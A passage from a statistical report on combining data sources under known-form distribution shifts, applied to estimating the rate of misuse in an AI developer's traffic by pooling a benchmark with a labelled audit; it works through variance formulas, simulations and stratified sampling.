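Combining alignments can also produce a restriction that none of them contains alone. Suppose one study is aligned in how often people with given traits fall ill, and a second, which recruits patients and healthy controls separately, is aligned in the traits of each group. Combining the first study with either the patients or the controls implies a distribution of traits in the target population, and the two distributions have to agree. Graham and colleagues show that this constrains the observed data even without any assumptions about the shape of the target distribution.

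Sometimes another study provides only a published estimate and its standard error. If it estimates the same quantity as the analyst's own data, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, as in an ordinary meta-analysis. Hu and colleagues extend this to published estimates of related quantities. Such an estimate helps only if the analyst's own estimates of the two quantities have correlated errors. Treating the published estimate as exact can make the result less precise than ignoring it would, because its sampling error passes into the result.

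### A shift of known form

Exact alignment may be too much to ask. If adults in the second town had more high blood pressure at every age, Li and Luedtke's method would have no use for the second town's rates. In the paper on weakly aligned sources, Li and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, show how to use such data if the difference follows a known formula. For an outcome y, features x and source s, they assume that

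p(y | x, s) = q(y | x) × w(x, y; β) / W(x; β)

where q is the target's distribution. The analyst has to know the form of the weight function w but not the value of β, which is a short list of numbers. W is the average of w over q(y | x), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

A common choice is the exponential tilt, w = exp(βy), which shifts probability towards larger values of y when β is positive. If y is 0 or 1, then w is 1 for "no" and e^β for "yes". W cancels when we take the odds:

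p(1 | x, s) / p(0 | x, s) = e^β × q(1 | x) / q(0 | x)

The log odds are therefore higher by β in every group. If e^β is 2, the second town's rates are 18% for adults under 50 and 67% for older adults, compared with 10% and 50% in the first town. Adding a term such as β₂xy to the exponent lets the shift vary with age.

*Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (2025) mentions older work that used exponential tilts for sensitivity analysis. The tilts represented patients dropping out of a study for reasons related to their outcomes, and the analysis showed how the results changed under different tilts. Here the analyst instead estimates the tilt from data.

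Whether a source counts as weakly aligned depends on the formula used for the tilt. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(βz) changes its mean but not its variance, so this form covers only sources that differ in mean. Adding a z² term to the exponent also covers sources that differ in variance. Neither version covers a source that follows a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

Some shifts have no unknown parameters. Li and colleagues give the example of a weak telescope that records only objects brighter than a known threshold, so the weight function is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

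The method also needs at least one exactly aligned source for each factor that matters, and the analyst has to know which one it is. With data from the second town alone, the agency couldn't tell how much of the high rate was due to the shift. A random sample from the target normally serves as the aligned source.

Overlap is necessary too, in each source the analyst uses. The efficiency results also require the density ratios to stay between fixed positive limits.

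Li and colleagues sketch how an analyst might choose a weight function for a COVID-19 vaccine. In a trial of 2,285 children aged 5 to 11, 19 caught the disease, so the 95% interval for the vaccine's efficacy was wide, from 67.7% to 98.3%. A second trial tested the same vaccine in 2,260 children aged 12 to 15. Li and colleagues suggest a formula in which the log odds of infection can differ between the two trials by a constant plus terms for vaccination and the children's characteristics. They would probably leave out a far larger trial, of 43,548 people aged 16 and over, because adults' health and immune systems differ too much from children's for even this formula to hold.

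### Building the estimator

Once the analyst has chosen a weight function, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write down an influence function for the quantity of interest, as if it were possible to sample the target directly. For many quantities, this is already in the literature.
2. Estimate how the outcome depends on the features and how the mix of features differs between sources. Flexible machine-learning methods are suitable for this.
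3. Estimate β by matching moments, which means finding the value at which the corrected source has the same averages as the aligned one. A further correction can refine the value, though it made little difference in Li and colleagues' simulations.
4. Put these pieces together into a first estimate of the quantity and an estimate of its efficient influence function. Then average the influence function over every observation from every source, and add the result to the first estimate.

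The one-step estimator is named after its last step. It works much like the doubly robust estimator, and the errors from step 2 also mostly affect the answer through their products. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows, these products have no effect on the answer in large samples.

### The cost of estimating the shift

Step 3 uses up data, and Li and colleagues' main theorem gives the cost. Let φ_known be the efficient influence function for an analyst who knows β, and let φ_β be the influence function of the best estimate of β. When β is a single number, the efficient influence function for an analyst who has to estimate it is

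φ_eff = φ_known − g × φ_β

where g measures how strongly the answer depends on β. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(φ_eff) = Var(φ_known) + g² × Var(φ_β)

The first term is the variance from pooling when the shift is known, and it is usually lower than the variance from the aligned source alone. The second term is the variance added by not knowing β. Li and colleagues prove that the total is never higher than the variance from aligned data alone, and they derive when it is lower. Pooling fails to help only if all the noise that a known shift would have removed is indistinguishable from an error in β. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the shift, so a source with a large shift can still be useful if the form of the shift is known. Even a small shift can make a source worthless if its form is unknown.

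In the example of the two towns, suppose the odds of high blood pressure are twice as high in the second town as in the first, in both age groups. If the agency knows the factor is exactly 2, pooling reduces the variance of the estimate of the first town's overall rate from 21.0 to 14.5. If it knows only that the factor is the same in both groups, the second survey adds no precision and the variance stays at 21.0.

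The reason is that in logistic regression, the standard model for log odds, giving each town its own constant makes the fitted number of cases in each town equal the observed number. The estimate of the first town's overall rate therefore equals the rate in the first survey, however many people the second survey includes.

The second survey does help with other questions, such as the ratio between the older and younger groups' odds. Doubling the odds in both groups leaves this ratio at 9, so both surveys measure it directly. Pooling them cuts the variance of its estimated logarithm by about half.

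Li and colleagues found the same split for a normally distributed variable whose source and target differ by exp(βz). Pooling does not make the estimate of the mean more precise, because the source's mean is used entirely to estimate β, but it does improve the estimate of the variance. The property of logistic regression also casts doubt on their vaccine example. Their suggested formula lets the shift differ between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, so the second trial's overall infection rates in both groups would be used to estimate the shift. The estimate of overall efficacy among children aged 5 to 11 would be no more precise in large samples, although comparisons between kinds of children might be.

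A more flexible weight function makes the loss more likely. Li and colleagues show this by tilting a normal distribution with a polynomial in z. As they allow higher powers of z, the gain for any quantity shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the density ratio can be any function, and there is no gain. Any two distributions with enough overlap have a density ratio, so assuming only that one exists does not narrow the set of possible distributions or change the efficiency bound.

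Li and colleagues therefore advise choosing the smallest class of weight functions known to contain the true one. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for surveys that combine a random sample with volunteers, where the chance of volunteering depends on the outcome. The variance of its final estimate includes the uncertainty from estimating the tilt. Estimating the tilt can therefore reduce bias without reducing total error.

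### A simulation with four sources

To measure the size of these effects, Li and colleagues simulated four sources of 2,000 observations each and estimated the average effect of a treatment on an outcome between 0 and 1. The first source matched the target exactly. In the other three, the outcome depended differently on the treatment and a covariate. The researchers varied the size of this difference across four settings and ran each one 1,000 times.

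They compared several estimators. One used only the first source, and another, naive pooling, treated all four sources as aligned. The others estimated the shifts, either with the correct weight functions or with extra parameters whose true values were zero. The table gives variances in units of 10⁻⁵ for the runs in which the covariate had the same distribution in every source.

| Estimator | Fully aligned | Strongly aligned | Moderately aligned | Poorly aligned |
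|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source only | 5.76 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Naive pooling | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.88 |
| Correct weight functions | 2.26 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| One redundant parameter | 2.53 | 2.75 | 2.78 | 2.97 |
| Two redundant parameters | 2.74 | 3.09 | 3.14 | 3.59 |
| Five redundant parameters | 3.59 | 3.86 | 4.31 | 5.21 |

Naive pooling always has the lowest variance, but it is safe only in the first column. In the poorly aligned setting, its bias is more than three times its standard error, and its 95% intervals contain the true effect only 9% of the time. Even in the strongly aligned setting, that figure is only 88%.

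With the correct weight functions, the variance in the poorly aligned setting falls from 5.76 to 2.66, which is equivalent to having about 4,300 observations from the target instead of 2,000. The other three sources supply 6,000 observations, so each of those observations adds as much precision as a little over a third of a target observation. The intervals contain the true value 94% of the time.

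Adding five redundant parameters removes most of this gain. The variance rises to 5.21, only 10% below the figure for the first source alone, and coverage falls to 91%. An analyst who includes extra terms to be safe may therefore gain little from pooling. In the fully aligned setting, estimating shifts that don't exist also raises the variance, from 1.50 to 2.26.

Li and colleagues also let the covariate's distribution differ between sources, so that some density ratios reached several hundred. Using the correct weight functions still roughly halved the variance in the poorly aligned setting, from 5.53 to 2.74. This is reassuring about poor overlap, but the simulations had only one covariate, and the researchers warn that other problems may require methods to stabilise the weights.

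### Two trials of an HIV antibody

Li and colleagues then applied the method to two trials of VRC01, an antibody given to prevent HIV infection. One enrolled women in sub-Saharan Africa, and the other enrolled men and transgender people who have sex with men, in the Americas and Switzerland. The antibody didn't prevent infection overall, but it did for strains sensitive to it.

The researchers wanted to know which genetic features of the virus go with a marker called PT80, which compares the amount of antibody in a person's blood with the virus's resistance to it. They had data from only 98 people who received the antibody and became infected anyway, 43 in the African trial and 55 in the other. The trials involved different HIV subtypes and routes of infection, so exact alignment was implausible. Writing Y for the logarithm of PT80 and X for the virus's genetic distance from a sensitive strain,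 they used the weight function

w = exp(β₀Y + β₁XY + β₂Y²)

If Y is normally distributed, this allows its spread to differ between trials and its average to differ by an amount that depends on X.

The researchers took each trial in turn as the target and added data from the other. Depending on the feature, this narrowed confidence intervals by 0.5% to 44% for the African trial and by 13% to 52% for the other trial. For genetic distance, the standard error stayed at 0.14 in the African trial but fell from 0.16 to 0.08 in the other.

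The largest gains are surprisingly big, since adding 43 perfectly aligned cases to 55 would make an interval only about 25% narrower if every case were equally informative. Cases in the African trial may be more informative for some features, for instance if the feature varies more there. The standard errors could also be too small, because they come from large-sample formulas and there are so few cases. Nobody knows the true associations, so we can't use the trial data to check whether the narrower intervals contain them as often as they should.

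### If the assumed form is wrong

These gains all depend on the weight function having the right form. If it doesn't, the estimator converges to the value implied by the closest distribution that the wrong form allows, and more data only narrow the interval around that value. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations by treating all the sources as aligned. The 95% intervals contained the average of the four sources' effects about 95% of the time, but that average wasn't the target's effect. When they swapped the weight functions between sources, coverage of the true effect generally fell as the sources became less aligned.

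*Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) examines what its estimator converges to when an assumed simple link between an experiment and a larger observational dataset does not hold.

In the supplement to their paper, Li and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis. The analyst chooses a number δ and assumes that the wrong weight function biases the treatment effect by at most δ at every value of the covariate. If the usual 95% interval runs from L to U, the adjusted interval runs from L − δ to U + δ. The interval from the aligned source alone does not need this adjustment.

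In the strongly aligned setting, the pooled interval is wider than the interval from the first source alone once δ exceeds about 0.005. The first-source interval extends 1.96 × √(5.76 × 10⁻⁵), or 0.0149, on each side of the estimate. The pooled interval extends 0.0099 before adding δ, which is 0.005 less. The true effect in the simulation is 1/6, so a possible bias of 3% of the effect cancels the benefit of 6,000 extra observations.

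The tolerance for bias also shrinks as the samples grow. With four times as much data from every source, both intervals would be half as wide, and a bias of 0.0025 would cancel the gain. The weight function therefore has to be more accurate in large studies than in small ones.

An analyst could instead use the data to decide how much to borrow, for example by testing whether a source matches the target and pooling only if it passes. Li and colleagues point out that such estimators aren't regular, so the efficiency bound doesn't apply to them. They do well when the shift is zero, much as Hodges' estimator does when the true value is zero. But they can do badly when the shift is slightly too small for the test to detect. Hu and colleagues had this problem with their adaptive method, which uses the data to exclude published estimates that don't apply to the target population. Its standard confidence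 intervals can be too narrow when two populations are similar but not identical, so they added a bootstrap procedure to widen them.

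## What pooling gains for a misuse rate

A misuse label takes two values, so the only number to learn in each stratum is the misuse rate, and outcome shift is a change in that rate. This makes the general theory simple enough to work out by hand. The calculations below are original to this report, though each step is standard.

To find the most a benchmark could contribute, suppose it is infinitely large, so the developer knows its exact misuse rate in every stratum. Zhang and Chen (2023) show why this simplification is sensible in *Optimal Estimation under a Semiparametric Density Ratio Model*. They study two populations that differ by a shift of known form, where one sample is far larger than the other. If the larger sample were infinite, an analyst would know that population's distribution and would need to estimate only the shift's few parameters. They prove that estimates for the population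 with the smaller sample approach the precision possible in this ideal case.

Let r be the benchmark's misuse rate in a stratum and p the rate in real traffic. Suppose the two differ by the same amount β on the log-odds scale in every stratum:

log[p / (1 − p)] = log[r / (1 − r)] − β

When misuse is rare, odds nearly equal rates, so the benchmark's rates are about e^β times the rates in traffic. In the invented example, the rates in traffic are 2, 50 and 800 per 100,000 for ordinary, sensitive and attack-like conversations. If e^β is 10, the benchmark's rates are about 20, 500 and 7,500 per 100,000.

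### If the developer knows the shift

A developer who knows β can subtract it from the benchmark's log odds to get the exact rate in every stratum of traffic. The developer then only needs to learn how much traffic falls in each stratum, and no uncertainty remains if it sorts all its conversations into strata.

If the developer sorts only the 100,000 audited conversations into strata, the estimate has a variance of (Σ qp² − θ²)/n, where q is a stratum's share of traffic, p is its misuse rate, and θ is the overall misuse rate. The relative standard error is 1.8%, compared with 26% for the audit alone. The developer would need to label about 22 million random conversations to reach 1.8% by labelling alone.

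A benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't bring the misuse rate's relative standard error below 9%, because the attempt rate still has to come from the audit.

### If the developer has to estimate the shift

Now suppose the developer knows that β is the same in every stratum but not what it is. It has to estimate β from the audit, which is a simple random sample of n conversations. Let yᵢ be 1 if conversation i is misuse and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the misuse rate that a given β implies for that conversation's stratum. The log-likelihood is

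ℓ(β) = Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Raising β slightly lowers pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). When we differentiate ℓ, this factor cancels the denominators that come from the logarithms, leaving

dℓ/dβ = −Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

The maximum-likelihood estimate makes this zero, so

Σᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ yᵢ

The left side is the number of positives the corrected benchmark predicts for the audit, and the right side is the number the audit found. Dividing both sides by n shows that the pooled estimate of the overall misuse rate is the number of positives the audit found divided by n, which is exactly what the developer would have reported without a benchmark.

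With the benchmark rates above, the uncorrected benchmark predicts about 137 positives in an audit of 100,000. If the audit finds 14, the developer chooses the β that reduces 137 to 14 and estimates 14 per 100,000. If the audit finds 20, the same procedure gives 20 per 100,000. These estimates would be the same if the benchmark had predicted 50 or 5,000 positives.

The result also holds, in large samples, when the developer knows the traffic shares exactly and uses those instead of the audit's own. The audit's information about β is n Σ qp(1 − p), and a small change in β changes the overall rate by Σ qp(1 − p) times as much. The variance of the pooled estimate is therefore

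[Σ qp(1 − p)]² / [n Σ qp(1 − p)] = Σ qp(1 − p) / n

Without the benchmark, each stratum's rate has variance p(1 − p)/(nq), and the overall rate weights that variance by q². Summing over the strata gives Σ qp(1 − p)/n again, so the relative standard error is 26% with or without the benchmark. Under the general theorem, pooling gains nothing in this case, as in the example of the two towns.

Insurers use the same equation to make the prices from a fitted model add up to the total claims in the data, which they call the balance property. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) states the theorem, which goes back to Nelder and Wedderburn. It covers regression models with an intercept, fitted by maximum likelihood on the model's natural scale, which is log odds for yes-or-no outcomes. Wüthrich points out that the theorem concerns only the fitting procedure, so it holds however the data arose.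 A developer with a random audit could therefore assume a badly wrong shift and still get the right overall rate on average, because the estimate equals the audit's own rate.

More complex shift models don't help if they keep a free intercept. Suppose the developer lets the log-odds shift be β₀ + β₁f(x), where f(x) might be the length of the prompt or a score for how attack-like it is. Differentiating with respect to β₀ gives the same equation as before, no matter how many other terms are added, so the fitted total again equals the audit's total.

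To gain precision on the overall rate, the developer has to know something about the level of the shift. Suppose it knew that only the attack-like prompts had been selected for breaking models, and that the benchmark's ordinary and sensitive prompts were perfectly aligned with traffic. The rates in those two strata would then be certain, so sampling error would come only from the 8 expected attack-like positives, and the relative standard error would fall from 26% to 20%. But the developer could hardly use the audit to check this alignment, since only about six positives would turn up in those two strata.

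The precision also depends on the scale on which the shift is constant. If the benchmark exceeded traffic by the same number of cases per 100,000 in every stratum, the large-sample formula would give a relative standard error of about 10%. The ordinary stratum would give a precise estimate of this gap because its rate is so low. But there is little reason to expect a constant gap, because a selection process that adds 20 cases per 100,000 among ordinary prompts would probably add far more among attacks.

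### Rates for single strata

The benchmark does help with the rates in individual strata, even when β is unknown. All of the audit's positives now contribute to estimating one number, β, and that number determines every stratum's rate. The variance for a stratum falls to

p²(1 − p)² / [n Σ qp(1 − p)]

from p(1 − p)/(nq) with the audit alone. The ratio of the two is the stratum's share of the expected positives, apart from factors of 1 − p that are all above 0.99. Ordinary conversations supply 1.8 of the 14.3 expected positives, so the variance of their estimated rate falls to 13% of what it was.

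| Stratum | Expected positives | Relative standard error, audit alone | With unlimited benchmark, β unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 75% | 26% |
| Sensitive | 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| Attack-like | 8.0 | 35% | 26% |
| All traffic | 14.3 | 26% | 26% |

Adding the benchmark improves every stratum's estimate but not their weighted average. With the audit alone, the errors in the three strata are independent, so they partly cancel in the average. An error in β doesn't cancel, because it pushes all three rates up or down together.

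Medical researchers do something similar when they move a risk model to a new group of patients. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, on acute stroke, describes "recalibration in the large" for when the new group may have a different incidence of the outcome. The researchers keep the old model's predictions on the log-odds scale and fit one parameter that shifts them all equally. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* explains that this aims to match the average predicted risk to the observed event rate. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* uses a version that first fits a model to the target and related data together, then refits the intercept on the target data alone. Recalibration is worthwhile because doctors want the risk for a particular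 patient; counting events would be enough to find the average risk.

A developer might also want to know how often ordinary users get forbidden help, or whether misuse is concentrated in one product. If the assumption of a common shift is right, the benchmark gives the exact ratio of the odds of misuse between strata. In the example, the odds are about 400 times as high in attack-like conversations as in ordinary ones.

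These gains depend on the shift being the same in every stratum. Suppose the benchmark overstates misuse in the ordinary stratum three times as much as in the others. The estimated ordinary rate will average 4.8 per 100,000 instead of 2, and the other two rates will be about 20% too low. The overall estimate will still average 14.3, so the error can't be detected from the total.

The developer could protect itself by giving each stratum its own shift, but it would then lose the gains from pooling. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that the balance property also holds within each category that has its own term in the model. The fitted positives in the ordinary stratum would therefore have to equal the positives the audit found there, and the relative standard errors would return to 75%, 47% and 35%.

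### Oversampling risky traffic

The finding that pooling doesn't improve the estimate of the overall rate depends on the audit being a simple random sample. A developer that can sort conversations before labelling them may prefer to label more of the risky ones. Suppose it still audits 100,000 conversations but takes 50% from the ordinary stratum, 20% from the sensitive one and 30% from the attack-like one. It would expect 1, 10 and 240 positives respectively, or 251 in all. To estimate the overall rate, it has to weight each stratum's rate by that stratum's real share of traffic.

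| Audit of 100,000 conversations | Relative standard error, audit alone | With unlimited benchmark, β unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 50% ordinary, 20% sensitive, 30% attack-like | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| All attack-like | No overall estimate | 3.5% |

Oversampling improves the estimate from the audit alone, but by less than one might expect from 251 positives. The estimate still depends on measuring the rate accurately among ordinary conversations, where the developer expects a single positive. Even the best division of the audit between strata would give about 15%.

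If we use the benchmark and assume a common shift, all 251 positives help estimate β, and the relative standard error of the overall rate is 1/√251, or 6.3%. The fitted total still equals the audit's total, but the audit no longer has the same mix as traffic, so this equality doesn't determine the rate in traffic.

The extra precision comes from extrapolation. About 96% of the positives are attack-like, so the developer learns mostly from attacks how far the benchmark overstates misuse, and applies the same correction to ordinary conversations. If the common shift were certain, as in the last row of the table, the most efficient audit would label only attack-like conversations and ignore 99% of traffic.

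Suppose again that the benchmark overstates the ordinary stratum threefold relative to the others. The attack-like positives will dominate the estimate of β, so the correction will leave ordinary misuse at almost 6 per 100,000 instead of 2. The overall estimate will average 17.8, which is 24% too high, a bias almost four times the reported standard error. A threefold understatement matters less, making the estimate about 8% too low.

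The audit would probably not reveal the problem. The pooled model would predict about three ordinary positives and the audit would find one on average, but when three are expected, an audit finds one or none about 20% of the time by chance. Pooling has a lower mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, than the oversampled audit alone only if the benchmark overstates the ordinary stratum relative to the others by a factor of less than about 2.2. The developer would need outside evidence to be confident of that.

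### If the developer roughly knows the shift

Developers may have some idea of β from earlier models or from other products. Suppose the best guess is right on average and has a standard deviation of τ on the log scale. A random audit that expects m positives contributes information m about β, and the outside knowledge contributes 1/τ². Information from independent sources adds up, so

variance with benchmark / variance with audit alone = m / (m + 1/τ²)

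The benchmark and the developer's knowledge of the shift therefore together add as much information as 1/τ² extra positives. If τ is infinite, they add none, as before. If τ is zero, the only remaining uncertainty is about the traffic shares.

If a developer knows the shift to within a factor of two, and "within" refers to one standard deviation, then τ is log 2, or 0.69, and the benchmark is worth about two positives (1/0.69²). If the developer instead means that it is 95% sure the shift is within a factor of two, τ is 0.35 and the benchmark is worth about eight positives. The table uses the one-standard-deviation reading.

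| Shift known to within a factor of | τ | Worth in positives | Relative standard error, audit of 100,000 | Relative standard error, audit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known | ∞ | 0 | 26% | 84% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.2 | 26% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.8 | 26% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 25% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 6.1 | 22% | 36% |
| 1.25 | 0.22 | 20 | 17% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 110 | 9% | 9% |

Two extra positives reduce the variance by 13% if the audit has 100,000 conversations and by 59% if it has 10,000. Either way, they save the developer from labelling about 14,600 more conversations. This helps an organisation that can afford only a small audit but makes little difference to one that already has a large audit. To halve the relative standard error of the larger audit, the developer would have to know the shift to within about 17%.

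A larger benchmark can't reduce τ, because adding prompts of the same kind doesn't show how those prompts differ from traffic. If the benchmark's estimate has a relative variance of v, the benchmark is worth 1/(τ² + v) positives. Suppose τ is 0.69 and the estimate has a relative standard error of 10%, so v is 0.01. The benchmark is then worth 2.04 positives, and an infinitely large one would be worth 2.08.

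Clinical statisticians face the same limit when they use an old trial to support a new one. Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, treat the old trial's effect as the new trial's effect plus an offset of uncertain size, an approach related to Pocock's 1976 bias model. Their example uses Topcat, a trial of the drug spironolactone in 3,445 people with heart failure, to support a planned trial of about 1,300. They allow the two trials' effects to differ by typically about 0.35 on the log scale, and Topcat then counts as 399 patients, 12% of its real size. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from this possible difference, so even an infinitely large Topcat would have reduced the variance of the forecast for the new trial by only about 5%.

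The other example is a trial in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. The trial had only 20 patients, and observational data on 70 more counted as 26 trial patients. Borrowing these data narrowed the trial's confidence interval by a third, a much larger gain than in the first example.

Röver and Friede give the spread of the offset a probability distribution instead of a single fixed value, so the old data lose influence if the two trials clearly disagree. With a fixed τ, a benchmark keeps the same weight however badly the audit contradicts it, so a developer that is overconfident about the shift will understate its error. Suppose a developer claims to know the shift to within a factor of 1.25, when its guesses are typically off by a factor of two. With an audit of 10,000, it would report a relative standard error of 22%, but the real figure would be about 65%. The value of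 τ therefore has to come from a record of how far off such forecasts have been in real deployments.

These formulas are rough when the audit is small. An audit of 10,000 would produce 1.43 positives on average and has a 24% chance of finding none, in which case the usual standard error doesn't exist. The relative standard error of 84% for an audit this size therefore shows roughly how large the error is, but it shouldn't be turned into a confidence interval.

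The idea of extra positives holds exactly in another version of the calculation. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, review how to express prior knowledge as an equivalent amount of data. If the number of positives is Poisson, the convenient way to describe prior knowledge of the rate is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After an audit of n conversations finds m positives, the average of the updated distribution is

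(a + m) / (b + n)

The prior acts like an earlier audit that found a positives in b conversations. The prior's relative standard deviation is 1/√a, so a developer whose prior has relative standard deviation τ has the equivalent of 1/τ² earlier positives. This is exact, even when a is small.

Suppose the corrected benchmark predicts 14.3 per 100,000 and the developer gives this forecast the weight of two positives. Then a is 2 and b is about 14,000. If an audit of 10,000 finds no positives, the combined estimate is 2/24,000, or 8.3 per 100,000. Under the combined distribution, the rate has a 95% chance of being below about 20 per 100,000, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 from the audit alone. If the audit finds four positives, the combined estimate is 25 per 100,000, between the benchmark's forecast of 14.3 and the audit's 40.

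### What a large sample from the wrong population can measure

*On efficiency gains via augmenting a tiny sample* (Chen, 2026) explains more generally why a huge benchmark can determine the ratios between strata but not the overall level. In its opening example, an analyst has 50 observations from a target population and 5,000 from an auxiliary one. The target population is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The density ratio between the populations is proportional to e^(βx), with β unknown, so the auxiliary population is also normal, with mean μ + βσ² and variance σ².

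Both populations have the same variance, so all 5,050 observations help to estimate it. The auxiliary sample also gives a very precise estimate of μ + βσ², but not of the mean μ itself, because a higher μ with a lower β would fit the sample just as well. Chen calls the set of equally good pairs an "unidentifiable curve". The auxiliary sample shows which curve contains the true pair, but only the 50 target observations can show where on it that pair lies.

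In large samples, the best estimate of μ has variance σ²/50, the same as that of the average of the 50 target observations. The best estimate of σ² has variance 2σ⁴/5,050, about a hundredth of the variance using the target sample alone. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for the normal distribution.

For misuse, the benchmark's log odds in a stratum equal the log odds in traffic plus β. Raising the log odds in traffic by 1 in every stratum and lowering β by 1 would leave the benchmark's log odds unchanged, so the benchmark alone can't determine the overall level of misuse in traffic, which behaves like μ. This shift also leaves the differences between strata unchanged, so they behave like σ² and the benchmark can measure them.

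Chen extends the idea to the Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets. It describes a set of variables that each take the value −1 or 1:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The h terms govern how common each value is, and the J terms govern how strongly pairs of variables are associated. If the chance of entering the auxiliary sample depends on each variable separately, the selection changes the h terms but not the J terms. A large auxiliary sample can then provide estimates of all the J terms, even though its frequencies are biased.

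In simulations with 200 target observations, Chen compared reweighting with the full-likelihood method, which fits the target distribution and the shift together. With two variables, the reweighted estimate of J stopped improving once the auxiliary sample reached about 20,000, because the small target sample limited the accuracy of the weights. The full-likelihood estimate kept improving, and at 100,000 auxiliary observations its mean squared error was 28 times lower than that of the reweighted estimate. With five variables, it was about 8 times lower.

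One variable could be whether a message looks like an attack, and another whether the reply is misuse. A benchmark may contain too many attacks and too much misuse and still give the correct strength of association between them. But if its creators kept attack-like prompts only if they had succeeded, and kept other prompts regardless, selection would depend on the combination of the two variables. J would then differ between the benchmark and traffic, and the developer could no longer take it from the benchmark.

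#### The cost of an unneeded term

The shift model also has to leave out differences that don't exist between the populations. Chen demonstrates this with five normal variables, 100 target observations and 10,000 auxiliary ones. The true shift affects the fourth and fifth variables equally, so the difference between their means is the same in both populations. The mean squared error for this difference was 0.00019 when the shift model had the correct form, but rose to 0.0183, almost 100 times as much, when Chen allowed each variable its own coefficient.

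The larger model still contained the truth, but it allowed the difference between the means to shift in the auxiliary sample. That sample could then measure only the sum of the real difference and the possible shift. Separating the two required the 100 target observations, which on their own would give an error of 0.02, so nearly all the benefit of the 10,000 auxiliary observations was lost. Reweighting gave an even larger error, 0.0309, so for this quantity the analyst would have done better to ignore the auxiliary sample than to reweight it.

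Leaving out a needed term can be worse. Chen also fitted a model in which the shift affected all five variables equally, when the true shift affected the first twice as much as the others and the third not at all. The estimated means of the first and third variables were off by about one standard deviation. The paper's table shows that the errors were concentrated in quantities involving those two variables, although the text describes them as large for every parameter. The estimated difference between the fourth and fifth means was as precise as before, because the model correctly assumed that the shift affected those two variables equally.

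#### Why the more precise method is less robust

The full-likelihood method requires models of both the target distribution and the shift, while reweighting requires only a model of the shift. Chen tested the effect of a wrong target model by drawing the target from a uniform distribution and fitting a normal one, while keeping the shift model correct. Reweighting estimated β consistently, but the full-likelihood method did not, and its error was much larger. The full-likelihood method fits both models jointly, so the wrong shape for the target distorted its estimate of β.

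Pooling may not produce the large gain even when the model is correct. The gain for a normal distribution depends on its variance staying the same when it is tilted by e^(βx). Tilting a uniform distribution changes its spread as well as its mean, so estimating the spread from the auxiliary sample requires knowing β.

A yes-or-no outcome in a few strata avoids part of this problem. Each stratum has a single rate, so the developer doesn't have to assume a shape for the outcome's distribution, and it can measure the benchmark's rates directly if the benchmark is unlimited. The developer can still be wrong about the shift. If it replaces the strata with a regression on the text of each conversation, it can be wrong about the regression too, and with an oversampled audit such errors would affect the overall rate. Chen recommends the full-likelihood method only to analysts who trust their model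 of the target, and advises those with no reasonable model of the shift to use the target sample alone.

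## Audits of real traffic and simulated deployments

An auditor with access to a developer's full logs can deliberately create a known shift between the labelled sample and real traffic. Suppose a classifier scores every conversation for how likely it is to contain misuse, and the auditor labels a larger share of the high-scoring conversations. The labelled sample will contain far more misuse than real traffic does, just as a benchmark would. But the auditor set each conversation's chance of selection, so they know the density ratio and don't need to estimate β.

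### Sampling with chosen probabilities

Let πᵢ be the chance that the auditor selects conversation i from logs of N conversations. The inverse-probability estimator counts each selected conversation 1/πᵢ times:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected conversations. A conversation with a 1 in 50 chance of selection therefore stands for 50 conversations. Over repeated samples, each conversation in the logs contributes πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ on average, so the estimator is unbiased even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier only makes it less precise. Every conversation does need some chance of selection, which is the overlap requirement again.

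A stratum with traffic share q, misuse rate p and k labelled conversations adds q²p(1 − p)/k to the variance. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when k is proportional to q√(p(1 − p)), which is nearly q√p for a rare outcome. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the invented example, misuse is 400 times as common in attack-like conversations as in ordinary ones, so Neyman allocation makes each attack-like conversation about √400, or 20, times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one.

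| How the auditor divides 100,000 labels | Ordinary | Sensitive | Attack-like | Expected positives | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic (q) | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 26% |
| Neyman allocation (q√p) | 58,000 | 29,000 | 13,000 | 119 | 15% |
| In proportion to expected misuse (qp) | 12,600 | 31,500 | 55,900 | 464 | 26% |

Selecting conversations in proportion to their risk finds 464 positives, but the estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample that finds 14. The auditor labels so few ordinary conversations that a single positive among them would add 7 per 100,000 to the estimate, about half the true rate. About 78% of such audits would find no positives among the ordinary conversations. Those audits' estimates would average 12.5 per 100,000 instead of 14.3, and their reported standard error of about 10% would be far too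 small.

More generally, if the chance of selection is proportional to p^γ, the variance is about

(Σ q p^γ) × (Σ q p^(1−γ)) / n

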